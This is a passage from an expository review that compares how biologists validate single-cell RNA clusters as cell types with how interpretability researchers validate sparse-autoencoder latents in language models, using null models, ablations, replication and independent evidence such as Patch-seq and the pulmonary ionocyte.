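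Continuous variation also makes the methods disagree. The ivy and neurogliaform cells of the hippocampus lie along a gradient with no gap, but cells at one end have different average gene activity from cells at the other. If clustering cuts this gradient in two, the null hypotheses of selective inference and count splitting are false, and with enough cells both methods should report a difference. So should recall, because its artificial genes don't follow the gradient. ClusterDE should not, because its synthetic population keeps the correlations between genes and so contains a similar gradient. That kind of null hypothesis is better for testing whether two types are separate. An analyst who only wants to find which genes change along the gradient can use count splitting, which Neufeld and colleagues designed for continuous trajectories as well as clusters.

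None of these tests measures how much a difference matters. If two clusters differ by 0.05 standard deviations in one gene, the typical $t$ is about 0.35 with 100 cells in each cluster and 3.5 with 10,000, so sequencing more cells makes the same trivial difference highly significant. Harris and colleagues' d′, the distance between two groups relative to their spread, doesn't grow with the number of cells. However, they calculated it on the same data they used to make the clusters, and even splitting a single bell curve in half gives two groups with a sizeable d′.

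The sixteen clusters in limb muscle may therefore include real subtypes, muscle cells in different states, and some remaining false splits. The p-values can't be used to tell these apart. Dividing and resting cells differ in the activity of many genes, so even a perfectly calibrated test should distinguish them. To learn whether the difference lasts, a biologist has to follow the cells over time or measure them in another way. Sant and colleagues did part of this by checking whether clusters made from RNA also differed in their surface proteins.

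## Null models and interventions for network features

Autoencoder scores need a baseline, just as p-values need a null hypothesis. We can't judge an average explanation score of 0.72 without knowing what an autoencoder scores when there is nothing to find. To get a baseline for cell clusters, statisticians simulate a single population and cluster it. Interpretability researchers can randomize the network they are studying, or parts of the autoencoder. They can also remove a single latent's contribution from a working network and see what changes.

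### Autoencoders on untrained networks

A language model's weights start out as random numbers. At that point it has learned nothing about language, and its predictions are useless. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on such networks to see whether the usual scores would drop. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

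- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding, so the same word never has the same vector twice

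A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. To score each explanation, a model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activate the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's. For smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

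The random networks' latents mostly responded to single tokens, such as "trainers", "papers", "small" or "tasks". Explanations of such latents are easy to write and often correct. The trained model had single-token latents too, but it also had one for economic development and business that responded to several words.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference by the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random networks. The control's latents also had high entropy, but their explanations were poor, so high entropy alone isn't a good sign. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations, a difference that the average score doesn't show.

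### What a random network keeps

A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input already has structure. Suppose the embeddings are sums of a few directions from a long list, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, so an autoencoder can still find the same sparse pattern. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found that these may add apparent structure. When they passed unstructured noise through a small random network, the output was almost as easy to reconstruct from a few latents as when the input was sparse. They leave open whether the results for transformers come from preserving sparse structure in the input or from adding apparent structure.

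Citing other interpretability researchers, a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the result but attributes part of it to the procedure for writing and scoring explanations. The commenter is also not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

A randomized transformer is untrained, but its input is still English text. If an autoencoder finds a latent for "small" in the transformer's activations, the latent correctly describes the text, and the activations carry that information. The experiment therefore shows that a good explanation score is no evidence that the network learned the feature, because the score can be just as high when the network has learned nothing. It doesn't show that latents from trained networks are spurious, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim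 this.

ClusterDE's synthetic cells likewise lack only the gap between groups. A null model can only test for what it leaves out. The control with noisy embeddings leaves out the words' identities, and the scores fall to chance, so it is a much easier test to pass than the random network.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, so their dictionary size and sparsity matched the data.

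In one version of the data, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of autoencoder recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8.

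In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

An autoencoder can reconstruct this well with the wrong directions because so many combinations are available. There are about $10^{51}$ ways to pick 20 directions out of 3,200, and in only 100 dimensions many of these sets can approximate any given vector fairly well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoder recovered every feature in its artificial data, but there were only 50.

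The artificial features are active independently of each other, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. They also ran the same four types on another synthetic benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again came closest to the true directions. The experiment still shows that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

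### Autoencoders with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could not learn properly. They built three of these baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when to activate each latent.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each latent starts with a random direction and may move, but its similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
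- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine which inputs activate a latent most. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder's directions.

They trained all of them on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them on three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test scores explanations in much the same way as before. In the probing test, a simple classifier has to recognize a concept, such as a person's profession, from the activity of the single most useful latent. The editing test replaces some of the latents' values for "Paris" with those for another city. The model should then place Paris in a different country but still give French as the language spoken there.

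The results that have drawn the most attention compare baselines with a fully trained autoencoder. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. The probing and editing scores come from different baselines. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

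| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline comes close to the trained autoencoder on every test, and the pattern makes sense given which part of the autoencoder each test uses. Probing uses only the latents' activity, which the encoder computes. The frozen-decoder baseline has a fully trained encoder, so its probing score of 0.69 doesn't show that random latents do well at probing. The frozen-encoder baseline is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.64. Guessing gives 0.5, so the frozen encoder still gets more than half of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents will match a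 concept by chance.

Editing also depends on the decoder, which turns the changed latents back into activations. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score 0.5. The frozen decoder scored barely higher, at 0.55. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, even fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can conclude little from the baselines doing about as well there.

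The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder at editing, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can move a latent a long way towards a real feature while staying within the 0.8 limit. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, but a latent doesn't have to match a feature exactly to be useful for changing it.

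### Are the differences larger than the noise?

With three seeds for each version, Korznikov and colleagues found that the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. It explained significantly more variance in all 30. The probing gap between 0.69 and 0.72 wasn't significant, but with so few runs, this doesn't show that the two versions are equally good.

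The probing test is also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated the same autoencoder several times with different seeds and found that, for probing with one latent, two single scores have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of 5 lowers this threshold to 0.004, so it would be better for comparing trained autoencoders with the baselines. Chanin also found that two other benchmark scores got worse at some settings as training went on, so a developer who relied on those scores would prefer an autoencoder that had hardly been trained.

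The abstract of an earlier version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The current version criticizes the evaluation methods and explicitly does not reject autoencoders. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion. If a partly random autoencoder gets most of a trained one's score, the score can't establish that the trained one's latents are features, though some of them may be.

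Retraining with another seed is a better way to tell the two apart. Two frozen decoders with different seeds would have almost no latents in common, because their directions are random and nearly perpendicular. Soft-frozen decoders should rarely agree either. If two latents from different starting points each move as far as allowed towards the same feature, their similarity is typically only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, well below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match. Yet about half the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 returned in nearly every run, so those latents can't just be random directions that the encoder learned to use. They might still reflect the text rather than anything the network learned, since an autoencoder trained on a random transformer could also find the token "small" on every run.

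### Knockoffs for latents

A researcher who checks thousands of latents for a connection with some property will find many by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to limit such false discoveries. The idea is similar to the artificial genes in the program recall. The test covered an autoencoder with 32,768 latents for Pythia 70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. It has these steps:

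1. Record how active each latent is on each sentence, and keep the 512 latents with the highest average activity.
2. For each of the 512, generate an artificial partner, the knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals do, but the program generates them without looking at the sentiment labels.
3. Fit one classifier that predicts the sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to zero.
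4. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of its latent's weight. A weight of 0.50 for the latent and 0.10 for the knockoff gives a score of 0.40.
5. Choose the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies the following condition, and select the latents that score at least $t$:

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of scores at or below } -t}{\text{number of scores at or above } t} \le 0.1$$

As in ClusterDE and recall, the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive scores are due to chance. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed, so at most 11 knockoffs can have beaten their latents by that much. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries on average.

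One of those assumptions is doubtful here. Enkhbayar generates the knockoffs as if the latents' activity followed a normal distribution, but most latents are inactive most of the time. One of the selected latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. A normally distributed knockoff would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so the classifier could treat a latent and its knockoff differently even if neither was related to sentiment. The true rate of false discoveries may therefore differ from 10%.

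A bigger problem is the word "real" in the title. The method tests whether a latent helps predict the sentiment of a sentence when the classifier already has the other latents. A latent for dates could be a real feature of the network and still fail, because dates don't help predict whether a reviewer liked the film. Enkhbayar describes the 75% of latents that failed as noise or spurious correlations, but they may concern something other than sentiment. Conversely, a latent for the word "excellent" would probably pass even if it came from a random transformer. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association need not be causal. The method can narrow a long list of latents to those worth studying for a particular task, but it can't show whether the network has or uses the feature.

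### Removing a latent from the network

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labels latents by what they respond to, which is the common practice, and then tests the labels by removing the latents from the network. The study used four autoencoders, for two layers each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, and divided 1,200 passages from Wikipedia into three parts:

- 60% for training the autoencoders
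- 20% for giving each latent a label
- 20% for testing what happens when the latent is removed

The label is the next token that is most enriched when the latent is active. If "York" is the next token at 0.1% of all positions but at 5% of the positions where a latent is active, its enrichment is 50. The study accepts a label if its enrichment is above 4.

Some latents will seem to predict a token only by chance in the passages used for labelling. Using separate passages for the removal test prevents the same coincidence from supporting the label twice. Splitting the passages avoids double dipping, unlike splitting the cells, because the autoencoder can process new text without any new grouping and the test measures a different quantity, the model's predictions.

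The study first tried the enrichment test on 16 null latents, four for each autoencoder: a random direction, a latent's direction with its coordinates shuffled, a latent's direction with noise added, and a latent that was almost never active. None passed, and their enrichment was at most 1.2, while the latents used to make the shuffled and noisy versions had values between 137 and 187.

This was an easy test, as the study acknowledges. The random, shuffled and noisy directions counted as active wherever the activation pointed even slightly in their direction, which probably happens at a large share of positions. A direction that is active at half of all positions can't have an enrichment above 2, whatever it represents. Latents from a random transformer would be a harder test, because one that responded only to "Los" would be strongly enriched for "Angeles" and should pass easily.

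The study then took the 150 most enriched latents from each autoencoder. For each one, it subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The removal counted as having the expected effect if it made predictions of the labelled token worse, and significantly more so than predictions elsewhere. As matched controls, the study removed latents from the same layer that had different labels but were active about as often and as strongly, and measured the effect on the same token.

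Of the 600 latents, 195 dropped out, nearly all because their token was too rare in the test passages. Removal had the expected effect for 45% of the remaining 405, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls (95% confidence interval for the difference: 29 to 58 percentage points). So enrichment helps a lot in predicting a latent's effect, but more than half of these strongly enriched latents failed the removal test.

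### What the removal test can miss

The model may still use a latent that fails this test. If several latents carry the same information, removing one may change little. Some latents do seem to overlap in this way, since 118 of those that dropped out had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend". The test also covers only effects on a single next token, so a latent for legal language might get the label "plaintiff" and fail, even though the model uses it to choose among many legal words.

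To check the test's sensitivity, the study also removed the directions along which a small step most changes the model's score for the labelled token. Removing these should affect that token, and the test detected 90% of them in Pythia 160M. The latents in that model had the expected effect 40% of the time and the matched controls never did, so low sensitivity is unlikely to explain most of the latents' failures there.

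This check did not work in Pythia 410M. In one layer, the test detected only 7% of the constructed directions, and for 93% of them, removing the direction affected the labelled token less than other tokens. But the test detected the expected effect for 42% of the latents in the same layer, so the problem may be the constructed directions rather than the test. Either way, we don't know how sensitive the test is in the larger model.

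The result also depends on the kind of intervention. Adding a latent's direction where the latent was normally inactive helped the model predict the labelled token for 65% of the latents. At least one of the two interventions worked for 70%. But the study did not use matched controls for adding latents, so we can't tell how often adding an unrelated latent would have helped too.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* specified its main comparison in advance, and the first run gave 46% for the latents and 7% for the controls. The three-way split was added after that run, along with other changes such as using the next token as the label instead of the current one. Changing an analysis after seeing the result is a risk, but here the figure for latents only moved from 46% to 45%. The 45% shouldn't be read as the share of latents that are real features. It covers only the most enriched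 latents of two small models, and it would be 31% if latents with tokens too rare to test counted as failures.

### Latents compared with simpler methods

Another way to judge latents is by whether they are useful. Much of the debate has been about steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output includes a certain concept. With an autoencoder, one sets the latent for that concept to a high value while the model generates text.

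*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and found that even simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning (training the model further). A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single zero gives zero. An answer therefore scores zero if a latent is set so high that the text turns to nonsense, however often the concept appears.

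Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark underestimated autoencoders because it relied on labels written by language models. If a label is wrong, the latent will steer the model towards something other than what the label describes. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by how well a latent's activity predicted the tag, dropped latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

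Autoencoders then did almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes little compute, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since the model had been trained to follow instructions. The unfairness doesn't matter if the goal is only to get a certain output, such as a poem about baseball.

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an independent attempt to make a model talk about the Eiffel Tower by steering latents. This worked better than the benchmark would suggest, but not as well as a plain instruction. Steering several Eiffel Tower latents together was hardly better than steering one well-chosen latent. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared steering a single latent with a simpler technique that uses the average difference between two sets of activations.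 The latent did better on mathematical problems and about equally well at following instructions.

The reply shows that some latents are good for steering. But it picks the best latents using labelled examples, whereas the main attraction of autoencoders is that they need no labels. Someone who already has a labelled set of posts about baseball can also train a classifier or finetune the model on them. Autoencoders have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, such as when a model gives an answer for an unexpected reason. Steering benchmarks don't test this case, because they start from a list of concepts.

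## Replication and independent evidence for cell types

Statistical tests of clusters usually use the same RNA counts that produced the clusters, so biologists need other data to argue that a cluster is a cell type. They can look for the cluster in another laboratory's cells, or check whether its cells also differ from other cells in something besides RNA, such as shape, surface proteins or position in the tissue.

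### Matching clusters between datasets

Each laboratory chooses its own names, so "Int1" in one paper may be "Sst Chodl" in another. Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*, introduced MetaNeighbor, a program that finds such matches without merging the datasets. It works as follows:

1. It selects genes whose activity varies a lot in all the datasets.
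2. It calculates how strongly each cell's activity in these genes correlates with every other cell's.
3. It hides the labels of one dataset and picks a type from the others, for example chandelier cells, the cortex's version of axo-axonic cells. Each cell in the hidden dataset gets a score, which is higher the more the cell resembles the labelled chandelier cells compared with cells in general.
4. It ranks the hidden cells by score and compares the ranking with their real labels.

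The result is an AUROC, the probability that a random cell of the right type ranks above a random cell of another type. Suppose the hidden dataset has two chandelier cells, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three cells of other types, with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The chandelier cell has the higher score in five of the six pairs that match a chandelier cell with another type, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the program ranks cells only against others from the same dataset, a technical difference that shifts a whole dataset has little effect.

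MetaNeighbor matched broad classes almost perfectly across datasets, distinguishing excitatory from inhibitory neurons with an AUROC of 0.99. Even random sets of genes averaged 0.80 at telling neurons from other brain cells, so a difference this broad must involve a large share of the genes. Rare cells weren't harder to match. When Crow and colleagues reduced the excitatory neurons from 20% of the cells to 1%, the scores barely changed.

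Fine subtypes replicated less well. Two laboratories had clustered inhibitory neurons from the mouse brain into 16 and 23 subtypes. Crow and colleagues added six types from their own laboratory, for a total of 45. They counted two subtypes as a match if each was the other's best counterpart, or if the AUROC was at least 0.95. By this rule, 24 of the 45 had a match, and these 24 formed 11 groups.

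Some of these 11 groups have better support than others. Six include a cell type that the laboratory had selected by genetic markers, ancestry and position, and whose shape and electrical behaviour it already knew. Clustering is the only evidence for the other five. For one of these, Crow and colleagues found no gene that was consistently more active in it than in other inhibitory neurons.

The 21 subtypes without a match aren't necessarily false, because one laboratory may have divided the cells more finely. For instance, nearly all the clusters with the marker gene *Pvalb* in one dataset had an AUROC above 0.9 with the same broad type in another, so they may be parts of one larger type.

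Crow and colleagues call their estimates optimistic because most of the clusters were themselves based on gene activity. But they also used the matches to make a prediction, which they tested in tissue. The gene *Ptn* was more active in one matched group, neurons with unusually long axons. When they labelled cells with active *Ptn* in the mouse cortex and stained for NOS1, a known marker of the group, they found both in a neuron with the expected long-range shape.

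### Two atlases of the same brain

*Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) applied MetaNeighbor to a much harder case. Two groups had each sequenced more than four million cells from the whole mouse brain. One used whole cells and found 5,322 clusters, and the other used only nuclei and found 5,030.

Almost every cluster had a counterpart in the other atlas with an AUROC above 0.95. These scores overstate how well the clusters match, because most of the comparisons are easy. Suppose a cluster and its closest neighbour each make up 1% of the cells. A method that can't tell the two apart, but ranks both above everything else, has an AUROC of about 0.995. French and colleagues therefore also compared each cluster's best counterpart with only the next best. The average AUROC fell to about 0.6, not much better than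 the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The marker genes showed the same problem. The atlases list a median of four per cluster, and these usually ranked the cluster's cells well above the rest of the brain. But only about 300 clusters in each atlas had markers that picked them out better than any other cluster. A biologist who stains tissue for these markers will therefore often label cells from neighbouring clusters too.

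French and colleagues found 2,009 pairs of clusters that were each other's best match. These pairs include about 40% of the clusters in each atlas, but the number alone is weak evidence. The measure gives the same score in both directions, so a pair is a mutual best match if its score is the highest of the 10,351 that involve either cluster. If scores were random, each of the about 26.8 million possible pairs would have a 1 in 10,351 chance of this, and we would expect roughly 2,600 mutual matches. Real scores aren't random, since a neuron rarely resembles a glial cell. But within a family of near-identical clusters, many mutual matches can still arise by chance.

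The location of the cells is better evidence, because neither the clustering nor the matching used it. For 81% of the pairs, most cells came from the same brain region in both atlases. This could still happen if MetaNeighbor found only the right family and that family was confined to one region. But the centres of matched clusters were 0.43 mm apart on average, compared with 0.95 mm for the next-best matches, so at least some of the matches must identify more than the family.

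Agreement also varied by region. It was highest in the cerebellum, where a few types make up most of the cells, and low in the hypothalamus, where cells are more diverse. Finer divisions replicated less well, as with the merged clusters in the section on resolution.

### Recording from a neuron before sequencing it

Even a perfect match between two RNA datasets can't show whether the cell types function differently. In Patch-seq, a researcher attaches a glass pipette to one neuron in a slice of brain, injects current and records how the neuron fires. Meanwhile, a stain spreads from the pipette through the neuron's branches, making its shape visible later. The researcher then sucks out some of the cell's contents and sequences the RNA.

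Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, did this with more than 1,300 neurons. They assigned 1,227 of them to 77 of the 90 RNA types that a parallel project had already defined, and reconstructed the shapes of about half the neurons.

The broad families of types were mostly distinct in electrical behaviour and shape as well as in RNA. For example, neurons of the *Pvalb* family fire fast, while those of the *Sst* family rebound strongly after an inhibiting current. Only two families of excitatory neurons overlapped a lot in how they fired.

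Types within a family had few clear boundaries between them. In the *Vip* family, how quickly a neuron's voltage responds to current changed gradually from one RNA type to the next. Scala and colleagues compared 200 pairs of types from the same family and found that the more two types differed in RNA, the more they differed in electrical behaviour (correlation 0.60). In one group of excitatory neurons, differences in RNA also correlated with differences in depth below the brain's surface (0.70).

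Noise in the recordings could make separate types look continuous, and Scala and colleagues can't fully exclude this. But noise shouldn't correlate with a cell's RNA, and in one highly variable *Vip* type, the cells with a weak rebound were those whose RNA was closest to a neighbouring type that also rebounds weakly. This pattern is hard to explain unless the gradient is real.

Some fine types were still distinct. Chandelier cells differed clearly from other cells in their RNA, and one chandelier type was also uniform in its electrical behaviour. Chandelier cells were also among the best matches in Crow and colleagues' study, with an AUROC of 0.99. Scala and colleagues suggest that the tree of cortical cell types looks more like a banana tree, with a few large leaves, than an olive tree, with many small ones.

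Patch-seq thus strongly supports the families and the gradients within them, but gives much less support to the boundaries that clustering places along those gradients. The method is also slow, and its data are incomplete. Thirteen of the 90 types had no Patch-seq cells, and some long, thin axons could not be recovered in full.

Cell types defined by shape don't always match those defined by RNA, either. *A Drosophila glial cell atlas reveals a mismatch between transcriptional and morphological diversity* describes a case in fly glia.

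### Proteins, location and descent

A faster method, CITE-seq, measures RNA and surface proteins in the same cells. Researchers add antibodies that stick to particular proteins and carry DNA tags, which the sequencer reads along with the RNA. Sant and colleagues used CITE-seq data from 159,827 human blood cells, with antibodies against 228 surface markers, to test CHOIR and five other clustering programs. They clustered the cells by RNA alone. For each program, they took the 50 most similar pairs of clusters and counted the proteins that differed between the two clusters in each pair. If none differed, they considered the split likely to be over-clustering.

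CHOIR found the most clusters without producing a pair that had no protein difference. Some settings of Seurat and two other programs gave more clusters, but some of those had no protein difference. Another program, Cytocipher, also avoided such pairs but found fewer clusters. It missed a group of naive T cells (which have not yet encountered their target) and a rare kind of dendritic cell, both of which CHOIR found.

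This test avoids double dipping, because the proteins played no part in forming the clusters. But a pair of clusters can fail it simply because the panel lacks a protein that distinguishes them. Sant and colleagues point out that they clustered on many more genes than they had proteins to check. RNA and protein levels also don't always agree. According to *Quantitative measures to assess the quality of cellular indexing of transcriptomes and epitopes by sequencing data*, RNA alone is often not enough to reliably detect some immune cells, such as gamma-delta T cells.

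Passing the test doesn't prove there are two types, because a cut through a gradient can also pass. The 200 cells in the section on significance follow a single bell curve, which an algorithm cuts in half. If a protein has a correlation of 0.5 with the gene, its average level differs between the halves by about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives a $t$ of about 6. The protein is independent evidence for the gradient, but it would support the boundary only if its levels showed a gap there.

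Position in the tissue can provide similar evidence. Sant and colleagues used CHOIR to cluster cells from mouse embryos by RNA, then looked up where the cells came from. The three kinds of heart cell it separated were all confined to the heart. But a type doesn't have to be confined to one place. Cells of the hardened outer epithelium were spread all over the body.

Biologists can also use lineage tracing to study which cells turn into which. They give certain cells a permanent genetic mark, which all the descendants of those cells inherit, and later check which cell types carry it.

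### The pulmonary ionocyte

Two groups independently reported a new type of cell, the ionocyte, in the lining of the airways. Montoro, Haber and colleagues (2018), in *A revised airway epithelial hierarchy includes CFTR expressing ionocytes*, and Plasschaert, Žilionis and colleagues (2018), in *A single cell atlas of the tracheal epithelium reveals the CFTR-rich pulmonary ionocyte*, both sequenced cells from the mouse windpipe. Ionocytes make up only about 1% of the cells in the airway lining, so a dataset of 10,000 cells would contain about 100.

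The small cluster drew attention because of the gene *CFTR*, which encodes a channel that lets chloride pass through the cell membrane. Mutations in *CFTR* cause cystic fibrosis, in which thick mucus and infections damage the lungs. The review *Mucins and CFTR* reports that 54% of all the *Cftr* RNA in the mouse windpipe came from this cluster.

Several kinds of evidence soon supported the new type. The two groups found it in human airway tissue and cultured human cells as well as in mice, and they saw the cells under the microscope by staining for the proteins its marker genes encode. Ionocytes were already known from the gills of fish, and similar cells from the skin of frogs. *Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates* notes that these have much the same gene activity, apart from *CFTR*. Lineage tracing showed that ionocytes descend from basal cells, the stem cells of the airway.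 *Roles of airway basal stem cells in lung homeostasis and regenerative medicine* reports that later work proposed an intermediate step through cells that resemble tuft cells, another rare type.

Montoro and colleagues also tested what ionocytes do by disabling *Foxi1*, a gene for a transcription factor the cells need. The mouse airways lost their *Cftr* activity, the fluid on their surface became abnormal and the mucus thickened, as in cystic fibrosis. Interpretability researchers use a similar test when they remove a latent to see what changes.

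It seemed natural to conclude that ionocytes secrete most of the chloride in the airways, and that cystic fibrosis is largely a disease of these cells. Later experiments complicated this:

- **Human cells.** In one set of airway cultures, those with more ionocytes had more CFTR activity. But when other researchers removed the ionocytes from such cultures by disabling *FOXI1*, the cultures secreted as much chloride through CFTR as before.
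- **Mice.** Airway tissue without *Foxi1* still transported ions in response to a drug that normally activates CFTR. *Functional Consequences of CFTR Interactions in Cystic Fibrosis* suggests that other cells or channels compensate. Mice with cystic fibrosis mutations don't spontaneously develop the lung disease anyway.
- **Ferrets.** These do develop the disease. The same review reports that disabling *FOXI1* reduced the chloride current through CFTR in ferret airway cultures by 69%.
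- **Direction.** *CFTR-rich ionocytes mediate chloride absorption across airway epithelia* set out to test whether ionocytes secrete chloride and concluded that they absorb it.

Researchers also revised the ionocytes' share of *CFTR*. Using more sensitive methods, they found that secretory cells account for most of it in human airways, although each ionocyte has more than any other cell, as *Next Decade Research in Asthma* explains. A secretory cell has about a tenth as much *CFTR* RNA as an ionocyte, but there are more than ten times as many secretory cells. The totals are similar, so a modest error in either ratio can change which type appears to account for more.

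The claim that ionocytes exist has held up much better than the first account of what they do. Staining, lineage and the resemblance to fish cells all support a distinct cell type, regardless of which direction the chloride flows. Knockout experiments were needed to learn what the cells do, but the results depended on the species and on whether other cells could compensate.

### Clusters made in the laboratory

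The ionocyte cluster was tiny and unexpected, and so are many clusters that exist only because of how a laboratory handled the tissue.

One cause is dissociation, in which a laboratory breaks up tissue, usually with enzymes, to sequence whole cells. This kills some fragile cells and can make others switch on stress genes within minutes. The cells that reacted most may then form a cluster that was never present in the animal. Sequencing nuclei largely avoids the problem because the laboratory doesn't have to keep whole cells alive while separating them. A cluster that appears in both of the mouse brain atlases is therefore unlikely to result from dissociation.

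Another cause is doublets, which are droplets that contain two cells (see the section on stability). Suppose 5% of 10,000 droplets are doublets, and half the cells are T cells and a fifth are B cells. Then 20% of the 500 doublets (2 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 100 droplets, will combine a T cell with a B cell. That is as many as the ionocytes in a sample of the same size. Measuring surface proteins doesn't necessarily help, because the droplet contains the proteins of both cells.

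Doublet-detection programs often disagree about which droplets in the same dataset are doublets, as *Derivation and transcriptional reprogramming of border-forming wound repair astrocytes after spinal cord injury or stroke in mice* reports from its team's earlier work. A lack of marker genes of its own is a useful sign that a cluster consists of doublets. Ionocytes pass this check because they express *FOXI1*, which is specific to their lineage.

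But a real intermediate type can fail this test. One type in the motor cortex has RNA intermediate between that of the *Sst* and *Pvalb* families, as a doublet would. Scala and colleagues found that its electrical behaviour is intermediate too. Since they recorded from one neuron at a time, doublets can't explain this.

### Stray RNA

When cells break open, their RNA leaks into the surrounding liquid and gets into droplets with other cells. This ambient RNA can make up from a few percent to about a third of a cell's counts. In the brain, most of it comes from neurons, so other cells seem to express neuronal genes at low levels.

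In *Neuronal ambient RNA contamination causes misinterpreted and masked cell types in brain single-nuclei datasets* (2022), Caglayan and colleagues found contamination by neuronal RNA in every type of glial cell (the brain's support cells), unless the laboratory had physically separated glia from neurons before sequencing. Some published neuron types differed from others mainly in how contaminated they were.

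The clearest case concerns oligodendrocytes, the glial cells that insulate axons. Earlier studies of nuclei had described a group of immature oligodendrocytes, but according to Caglayan and colleagues, these were glial nuclei with stray RNA in them. The earlier interpretation was plausible because the brain does make new oligodendrocytes, and an immature cell could well have unusual gene activity. When the researchers removed the contamination by computer, they found rare progenitors already committed to becoming oligodendrocytes. The stray RNA had hidden these cells, which had not been identified in most earlier datasets of the adult human brain.

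Contamination can also look like an effect of disease. *Ambient RNAs removal of cortex-specific snRNA-seq reveals Apoe+ microglia/macrophage after deeper cerebral hypoperfusion in mice* compared mice with reduced blood flow to the brain with control mice. Before correction for ambient RNA, some nuclei fell where the clusters for neurons and immune cells overlapped. Most of these nuclei counted as neurons in the control mice and as immune cells in the mice with reduced blood flow.

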